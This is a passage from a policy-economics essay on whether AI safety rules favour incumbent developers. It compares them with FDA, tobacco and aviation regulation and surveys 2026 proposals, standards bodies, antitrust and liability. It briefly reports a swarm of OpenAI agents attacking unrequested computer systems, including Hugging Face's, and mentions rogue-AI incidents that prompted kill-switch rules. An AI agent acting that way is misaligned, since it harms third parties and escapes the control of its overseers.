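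The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approving the first devices of a type. Approval went faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines for that type, which suggests that pioneers waited longer because the regulator was still learning how to evaluate their devices. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Earlier researchers had found the opposite for drugs, with the first products getting approved faster.

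If an AI regulator learned the way the FDA did with devices, OpenAI or Anthropic would bear most of the burden of its learning. A newcomer six months behind them would meet examiners who already knew which tests to run.

Drugs are the best counterexample to the idea that strict approval keeps small firms out. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through trials and review. Yet in *The importance of new companies for drug discovery* (2010), Robert Kneller traced the inventors of 252 drugs approved in the United States between 1998 and 2007 and found that biotechnology companies and universities had discovered about half of the scientifically innovative ones.

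Small biotechnology firms can afford the wait for approval partly because patents block imitators afterwards. They can also license a promising drug to a large company, or sell themselves to one, which then pays for the final trials. The large company often sells the resulting drug, so a market can have many inventive newcomers without any of them displacing the incumbents.

An AI developer has no protection as strong as a drug patent. Rivals can overtake its model within months or train on its outputs, so investors have less reason to fund a long wait for approval.

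### Tobacco

Philip Morris USA, the maker of Marlboro, spent years supporting a bill to put tobacco under the FDA's control. Its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Congress passed it as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, when Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market.

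The 2009 Tobacco Control Act favored existing brands, including Philip Morris's Marlboro. Any tobacco product on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 could stay on sale without FDA review. The maker of a newer product had to show either that selling it was appropriate for the protection of public health or that it was substantially equivalent to an older product. Products launched between February 2007 and March 2011 could stay on sale during the review if the maker applied in time. Later products could not be sold until the FDA had authorized them. The FDA issued its first findings of equivalence, for two Lorillard cigarettes, in June 2013, four years after the law passed. The law also restricted advertising, which new brands need more than established ones like Marlboro.

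US tobacco law lets products that were on sale by February 2007 stay on the market without FDA permission. This exempted ordinary cigarettes already on sale, which are generally more dangerous than e-cigarettes. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in America by then, so nearly the whole industry needed permission when the FDA extended the law to it in August 2016. The FDA let existing e-cigarettes stay on the market for the time being, and a court later set a September 2020 deadline for applications. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products.

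By July 2025, the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products from four makers:

| Maker | First authorisation | Link to a large tobacco company |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds (Vuse) | October 2021 | Belongs to British American Tobacco |
| Logic | March 2022 | Belongs to Japan Tobacco |
| NJOY | April 2022 | Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, bought it in 2023 |
| Juul | July 2025 | Altria owned 35% of it from 2018 to 2023 |

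NJOY was independent when it won its first authorisation, so a smaller company could win approval. Within about a year, the parent of the country's largest cigarette maker owned it. Juul waited five years for its authorisation, and in that time the FDA issued a refusal and later withdrew it. Juul kept selling for most of those years because its product was already on the market. Any company that invented a better e-cigarette in 2017 could not legally sell it until the FDA authorised it.

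Many sellers ignored the law, and flavoured disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, spread through vape shops and convenience stores. Altria told investors in early 2025 that illicit products made up more than 60% of the American e-cigarette market. Altria has a reason to prefer a high estimate because it wants stricter enforcement, but the FDA's seizures and warning letters show that unauthorised brands were widespread.

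The 2009 law therefore gave Marlboro lasting protection from new legal cigarettes, while the companies that had paid to get e-cigarettes approved lost much of the market to sellers who had not. The outcomes differed partly because smokers had little reason to seek out an illegal new cigarette, whereas the unauthorised e-cigarettes came in flavours that the FDA had mostly refused to allow.

### Proposals to approve AI models

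American state laws on frontier AI have so far relied mainly on disclosure, but several proposals from 2026 would go further. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could bring those dangers sooner. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

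Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, its Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Many newcomers would therefore have time to grow before the rules applied to them.

Anthropic's detailed framework is also less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, a developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months, which an independent evaluator would review. A government agency could intervene if the evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if it found a significant risk of catastrophe. One option would require the agency to go to court first. A developer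 in good standing could apparently release a new model without prior approval, so its position would be closer to the $2 million row in the opening example than to the $62 million row.

OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, is even milder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposed evaluator could not block a release. A House bill that would require testing of frontier AI has been under deliberation since 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026).

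California may move first. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September after alarm over incidents with rogue AI. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

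- have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- require independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment
- make companies develop verified ways to shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

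The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A California bill called the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

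Testing during training could burden an entrant more than testing before release would. The entrant would have to pay evaluators, and perhaps wait for them, before it had a finished model to show investors.

### Light review of updates

Aircraft makers need a type certificate for each new design. A maker that changes a certified design can apply to amend its certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes. Unchanged parts can often meet older standards. Boeing's 737 received its certificate in 1967. The 737 MAX, with new engines and flight-control software, entered service 50 years later on an amendment to the same certificate. Airbus used the same approach for the A320neo, an update of a design from the 1980s.

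A newcomer has no existing certificate to amend, so it must have its whole design certified. The Canadian company Bombardier designed the C Series airliner from scratch to compete with the smallest Boeing and Airbus jets. It ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and Bombardier handed control of the programme to Airbus in 2018. Most of that money went on engineering that the aircraft needed anyway, so the case is weak evidence of how much certification added to the cost.

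Reviewing only the changes to a design saves work when the old version has a long safety record, but it can miss how a change affects the rest of the machine. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

Anthropic's framework contains a mild version of this advantage. A developer would have to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model that is materially more capable than any covered model it has released before. It would also need to publish one if the new model had weaker safeguards. Because the comparison is with the developer's own earlier models, an incumbent could release a cheaper model slightly less capable than its best one without a new system card, while a newcomer releasing an equally capable first model would need one.

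This difference hardly matters on its own, because a system card costs little compared with a training run, but it would matter a great deal if lawmakers used the same test to decide which models need permission. They could avoid the problem by comparing a new model with the best one already approved from any developer, much as the FDA lets the maker of a Class II device cite a competitor's product. Developers catching up with the leader would then get the lighter review. An examiner would still have to check their safeguards, since equally capable models can differ a lot in how easy they are to misuse.

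### Exemptions for released models

AI models lose their value far sooner than a cement plant, which can run for decades, or a cigarette brand like Marlboro, which sells much the same product year after year. If the incumbent's older model in the opening example earned only $2 million a month because rivals had caught up, a six-month wait would cost the incumbent $50 million, much closer to the entrant's $62 million. But rivals can catch up only by releasing new models, so a review that held back every new model would keep the old ones valuable for longer.

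The risk reports Anthropic proposes would cover all the models a developer offers to customers, and in extreme cases an agency could restrict models already in use. But one of the ordinary penalties would stop a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation. An incumbent under such a ban could keep selling its existing models, while a newcomer that broke the same rule before its first release would have no income.

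### Queues and fees

Even a rule with no official waiting period can create a queue if there are too few evaluators. Suppose they can complete 20 reviews a year and developers request 30. After two years, the backlog is 20 reviews, and a developer joining the queue waits a year. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. California has passed a law to certify such organisations by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

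Amodei warns in his essay that AI will produce so many drug candidates that the FDA will be unable to keep up unless it changes how it works. An agency that reviewed AI models could have the same problem, since developers increasingly use AI to build those models.

When developers have to queue for evaluators, a large developer has an advantage because it is a regular customer. It can book evaluators months ahead and keep staff who know what evaluators will ask. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Random assignment would also make it harder for the largest companies to reserve the best evaluators.

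Fees are a smaller obstacle. Stan reports that one investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which developers bill for model use. OpenAI paid for them. The same bill would be 0.8% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, and about 0.3% of what MiniMax spent on a year of research computing. A regulator can also charge small firms less. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

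### Shutdown orders and caps on self-improvement

Some of California's recommendations could burden incumbents more than challengers. An emergency shutdown does the most harm to a company with millions of paying customers, while a company with nothing on sale has no product to shut down. Developers that publish their weights, as many challengers do, are an exception because they cannot switch off copies that run on other people's computers. If the state required every developer to be able to shut down its models, these developers might have to stop publishing weights or stay out of California.

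The effect of a cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on when it was imposed. An early cap would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use in building the next ones. If the cap came after one company had used recursive self-improvement to pull ahead, that company would keep the resulting model, but its rivals could not catch up the same way. The cap would then protect that company as a grandfather clause would, even if the law contained no exemption.

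## How established firms influence the rules they must follow

Lawmakers who want to regulate a new technology usually have to ask its makers how it works, and the makers have a financial interest in what they answer. For example, Philip Morris USA spent years lobbying for a tobacco law that later protected its Marlboro brand. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public.

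A rule can burden small firms more than large ones even if nobody intends it to. But an incumbent that helps write the rule can push for the version that costs its rivals most, or for one so weak that it costs nobody much. A weak rule would leave the public exposed but do little to keep newcomers out.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can fix minimum prices, hold back a substitute product or limit the entry of new firms, things an industry can rarely do for itself. Stigler thought established firms would often prefer limits on entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it.

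His theory depends on how unevenly a rule affects people. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and gives four companies $50 million each. Hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting over $2, but each company could afford a permanent staff of lobbyists.

Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking freight from American railways in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. The railways were large and established, but they did not get tight limits in every state. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later added that a politician who needs votes won't give an industry everything it wants, because at some point its customers will notice.

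### When a costly rule pays

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. Rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the firm can raise its own price. This can be profitable immediately, whereas a firm that tries to ruin its rivals by selling below cost must first take losses.

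Suppose one rival can only just make money at the going price, and customers still need what it produces. If that rival's cost per unit goes up, the market price has to rise by the same amount or the rival will stop selling. For each unit the incumbent sells,

gain = rise in market price − rise in the incumbent's own cost

| Case | Incumbent's added cost | Price-setting rival's added cost | Incumbent's gain per unit |
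|---|---|---|---|
| Rule costs the rival more | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Rule costs the incumbent more | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Incumbent already does what the rule requires | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Rule does not reach the rival | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The incumbent may lose some sales when the price rises. If it sold 100 units at a margin of $10 before the rule, it earned $1,000. At a margin of $13, it earns more than that if it sells at least 77 units. The price may also rise by only part of the rival's extra cost. In the first case, the incumbent breaks even if the price rises by 40% of that cost.

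This calculation applies only to rivals whose costs affect the market price. A start-up with a handful of customers has no such effect, so driving it out would bring the incumbent no gain today, though it might prevent a threat later. A fixed cost, such as that of writing a safety framework, does not make the next unit more expensive to supply, so it affects prices only if it drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. A rule that requires developers to screen every request would fit the table better, because it raises the cost of each one.

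OpenAI and Anthropic would be in the last row of the table if a safety law raised their costs but did not apply to the hosts of cheap open-weight models, which help hold prices down.

In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) looked for this kind of gain in American manufacturing by studying how workplace-safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits in the 1970s. They separated a rule's direct effect, the cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gets when the same rule costs its competitors more. The indirect effect can arise because small plants pay more per unit to comply, or because inspectors are stricter with some plants than with others.

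Bartel and Thomas found large indirect effects. Big, unionised firms in the older industrial states tended to gain at the expense of smaller, non-union firms and of firms in the South and West. Workers at the favoured firms shared the gains through higher wages. This supports Salop and Scheffman's argument that a costly rule can leave some of the firms it covers better off. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, because a firm can gain from a rule it opposed.

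### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a common kind of political alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other, and a politician could please both by supporting the bans while talking only about the Baptists.

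A clean-air campaigner may not mind how a power station reduces its pollution, but a coal producer minds very much. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described an example from the 1970s in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Power stations could have cut sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East joined environmentalists in backing a rule that, in effect, made new power stations install expensive scrubbers whichever coal they burned. The rule removed much of the reason to buy western coal.

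The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from barriers to entry as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so it stands to lose if he is right about those barriers. By Yandle's logic, one can check his claim by examining each proposal for terms whose removal would matter to an incumbent but not to campaigners.

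### Capture inside a standards body

Firms can also capture a private organisation whose rules others follow. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in more kinds of building. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and paid their expenses. The recruits voted as the steel companies told them to, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

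A plastic conduit maker brought an antitrust suit against Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube from the claim. Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor and leading authority on American antitrust law, writes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that the association later reversed itself and the use of plastic conduit grew rapidly.

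In the *Hydrolevel* case, decided in 1982, a few people used a safety code against a competitor. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading maker of such devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes the code for boilers. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. The leading firm's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing from the scheme.

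Courts are still generous to standards bodies. Hovenkamp explains that they judge a genuine standards body under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's effect on competition instead of condemning it outright. A challenger must show that the body has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, the court said that a maker who failed to win approval had to show discrimination compared with its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable."

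This test would catch an AI standards body that failed a newcomer's model and passed an equally safe one from Google, but probably not a reasonable standard, applied to everyone alike, that cost the newcomer 40 times as much per dollar of revenue. Antitrust law therefore does little about the burden of fixed compliance costs.

Companies have even more freedom when they lobby a government. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways could campaign together for laws against trucking companies, even if their only aim was to hurt the truckers. The steel companies could probably have asked every city council in America to ban plastic conduit without breaking antitrust law. They faced antitrust liability because they rigged a private vote. AI companies that want to write rules together run less legal risk by asking Congress for them than by agreeing on them in private.

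### From Altman's licence to Anthropic's quarrel with the White House

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. He said that the rules should not hold back small start-ups, but critics accused him of trying to keep new competitors out of the market. By May 2025 he had changed his position, and he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

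In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had backed, SB 53, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

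Sacks and Amodei were partly arguing about different things. An exemption keeps a law from directly burdening the smallest firms, but it does not show why Anthropic supported the law or what would happen to a firm that outgrew the exemption.

### Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to customers the government had vetted.

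Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode a wake-up call. On 14 July he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by brokerage firms and polices them under government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the new body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous abilities. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

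Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The leaders of the big developers still disagreed about who should make the final decisions. Amodei had called in June for a federal agency that could block a model, while Altman wanted an American-led international forum, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

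The June freeze gives incumbents a selfish reason to want formal rules, even if those rules don't raise their rivals' costs. A 30-day review with published tests would be much easier to plan for than an order that arrives overnight.

Industry money is a more obvious route to capture. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, and FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a board can become less independent if its public members acquire conflicts of interest. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep all industry money away from the people who decide what "safe" means.

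Within days of Hassabis's proposal, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which retells an article in The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

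### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than testing and called for AI companies to slow down. His two reasons were that AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

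His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

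Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to make other frontier companies match it. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

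By December the first step was becoming a general requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is less demanding than giving evaluators desks inside the company, but developers no longer choose whether to do it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

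OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had described. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

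The authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set standards for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need testing. According to 李, the companies had not settled who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. They also had not set out how it would enforce its standards, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

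The organisers did not expect to test models from Meta or from most open-weight developers in the first round, so at first the authority would cost its founders money and most of their challengers nothing. The danger to challengers would come later, if their models became capable enough to fall under standards that these developers had no part in writing. Some people in the industry already feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

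The authority does not appear to have opened by early December, and Congress may act before it does. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious federal bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. If it passed, a private authority would have much less to decide.

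### The antitrust exemption

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust law is very strict about competitors who simply agree to produce less. Hovenkamp considers a private agreement to restrain innovation unlikely to work, because profit-seeking companies would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much too slow. He allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' attitude.

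A slowdown can save developers money even if it keeps no competitors out. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research just to stay level with each other. If they agree to spend $6 billion each, they stay level and save $4 billion apiece, while their customers wait longer for better models. The saving lasts only until someone outside the agreement catches up, so two companies acting out of self-interest would want the limits to cover their challengers. Two companies sincerely worried about safety would want the same, because a challenger that raced ahead could build the kind of model they feared.

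Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To a critic this sounds like a cartel, but it also fairly describes what a company would need if it worried about being the only one to slow down.

Antitrust risk can also deter harmless cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage developers from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even when the benefits are clear. The competition lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* he describes several existing ways to do so, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

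Most antitrust experts seem to think an exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a politically mixed panel, and nearly all the answers published in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from Congress. Many of the experts did want guidance from the antitrust agencies, for instance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

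Another expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to weigh that argument against the harm to competition. If an AI company defended a slowdown by pointing to catastrophic risk, a court could refuse to consider that argument too, however good the company's evidence.

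Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. No exemption appears to have become law by early December, and the administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". The SAFE AI Act would instead let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities. If it set a limit, companies would not need an exemption to agree on one among themselves. But the bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

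### The critics and the companies' replies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Joe Lonsdale made a similar complaint about an oligopoly. According to Open Magazine, he criticised people close to OpenAI and Anthropic for funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules.

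Hassabis's proposal answers part of this. It reserves seats on the board for open-source representatives, and its rules would apply to every frontier model, open or closed, wherever it came from. He also told Axios that future proprietary models from the big developers would be a source of danger, so his warning was not limited to his competitors' models. But these promises concern a body with government backing, which the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned does not have. Gomez's question about who gets to take part was still open when the plans for that authority became public.

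Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. This matches the third row of the table, where the incumbent pays nothing extra and its rival pays 5. Any careful company is in this awkward position, because critics can call its support for a testing law self-serving if it already does the testing, and could call it hypocritical if it didn't.

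Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. If the company pays them what it pays its own staff, they depend on it, and if somebody else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks bank supervisors stay independent because the law puts them inside banks and large fines back them up. Amodei also compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, and he too wants governments to require companies to have them. The two differ mainly over whether the arrangement is worth much before governments require it.

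Hanley and Rao called the exemption request a ruse, but they offer a way for the companies to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, attacked companies for requesting more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits themselves, and he doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

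The two requests can be consistent. A company that wanted a slowdown but did not expect Congress to act soon might ask for permission to arrange one in the meantime. Ferguson's suspicion would be more plausible if the companies rejected a government-run slowdown but still wanted the exemption.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and co-authors (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. They counted how many of the experts raised each channel:

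| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information others get | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals, and less that it would shut out newcomers. Seventeen interviews cannot show how often each channel works, and the experts may have noticed public efforts to set the agenda more easily than private efforts to control information. Still, critics who warn that safety rules will create an oligopoly are describing only one form capture could take.

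The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially prone to regulatory capture. Several conditions that favour capture elsewhere are present in AI. A few rich companies have a great deal at stake, and the public cannot easily judge whether a test of a model, for deception for example, is a good one. Most of the people who can judge work for the companies or might want to. 李 reports that some members of the group planning the new authority thought the government's own testing centre lacked the resources to keep up with frontier models. A regulator in that position has to rely on the firms it regulates for expertise.

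These conditions are a reason to expect established companies to influence the rules, but we can't predict from them the direction of that influence. Companies can use the same expertise to make a test expensive for rivals or easy for everyone to pass.

### Large companies that oppose safety rules

Many large AI companies dislike safety rules, which we might not expect if the rules protected them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections helped stall the White House plan in 2026. Huang has also said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

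Much of the industry's political money has also gone toward opposing regulation. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It has campaigned against state regulation of AI and targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

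This is consistent with Salop and Scheffman, who never claimed that every large firm gains from regulation. Nvidia's and Meta's positions both make commercial sense. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales without hurting any competitor. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so rules on open-weight models could cost it more than Anthropic.

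Once we know a company's position, we can usually find a commercial reason for it. A better test would predict positions in advance. If companies supported rules mainly to burden rivals, those already doing most of the required work should be the keenest. Anthropic fits that prediction, but OpenAI doesn't fit it well. It already had its own safety framework when it opposed SB 1047, and in 2026 it was helping to plan a standards body while its president funded opponents of state regulation. OpenAI may prefer one national standard to many state laws, which would explain both. A single standard would save it money, but would also save smaller developers money.

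Divisions among companies also make regulatory capture harder. The four companies in the earlier example could lobby for their $50 million each because they all wanted the same thing. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a federal standards body, but two rich companies with different interests helped stop it.

### Sincere and self-serving support

A company's public statements are weak evidence of its motives, since a sincere company and a cynical one would say much the same. The detailed rules it supports are better evidence. A company that mainly fears an accident should accept tests that its own models might fail, an enforcer it can't control, and the expense of building testing tools that its rivals can use for free. A company that mainly wants protection from competition would be more interested in who may join the standards body, and would resist any duty that cost it more than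 it cost its rivals.

Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them, which is also some evidence that its support for strict rules is sincere. But a company can accept an easy duty early in the hope that others will be required to accept it too. If Anthropic kept supporting strict rules after falling behind, when a slowdown would protect a competitor's lead, that would be stronger evidence.

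Knowing exactly why people support a rule is not enough to determine its effects. The Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales were sincere, but the bans still made money for bootleggers. Makers of steel conduit warned that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a fire. They had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but the way to check their claim was to burn plastic conduit and test the smoke.

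## How reputation and liability weigh on large, well-known firms

Plaintiffs have more to gain from suing a company with billions of dollars, and the press has more reason to cover one that millions of people use. Newcomers usually have less money and are less well known. Both differences raise r, the incumbent's expected loss per unit, in the relative burden calculation.

### What a firm with few assets can lose

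A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on precautions that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precautions are worth taking because they would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A rich firm that would have to pay for the accident takes them, since they cut its expected damages by $10 million. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, so the same precautions cut its expected loss by just $0.5 million, and it doesn't take them.

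Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm it would do and y the firm's assets. Society does best if the firm minimises

x + p(x)L

but a firm whose assets are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, assuming it cares only about its average outcome. It therefore takes too little care, and with few enough assets it takes none. It may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

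How much a firm saves by taking precautions depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court considered the $5 million precautions reasonable care, a firm that took them would owe nothing after an accident, so the precautions would remove its liability for the whole 2% risk.

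| Firm's assets | Saving from precautions, strict liability | Saving from precautions, negligence rule |
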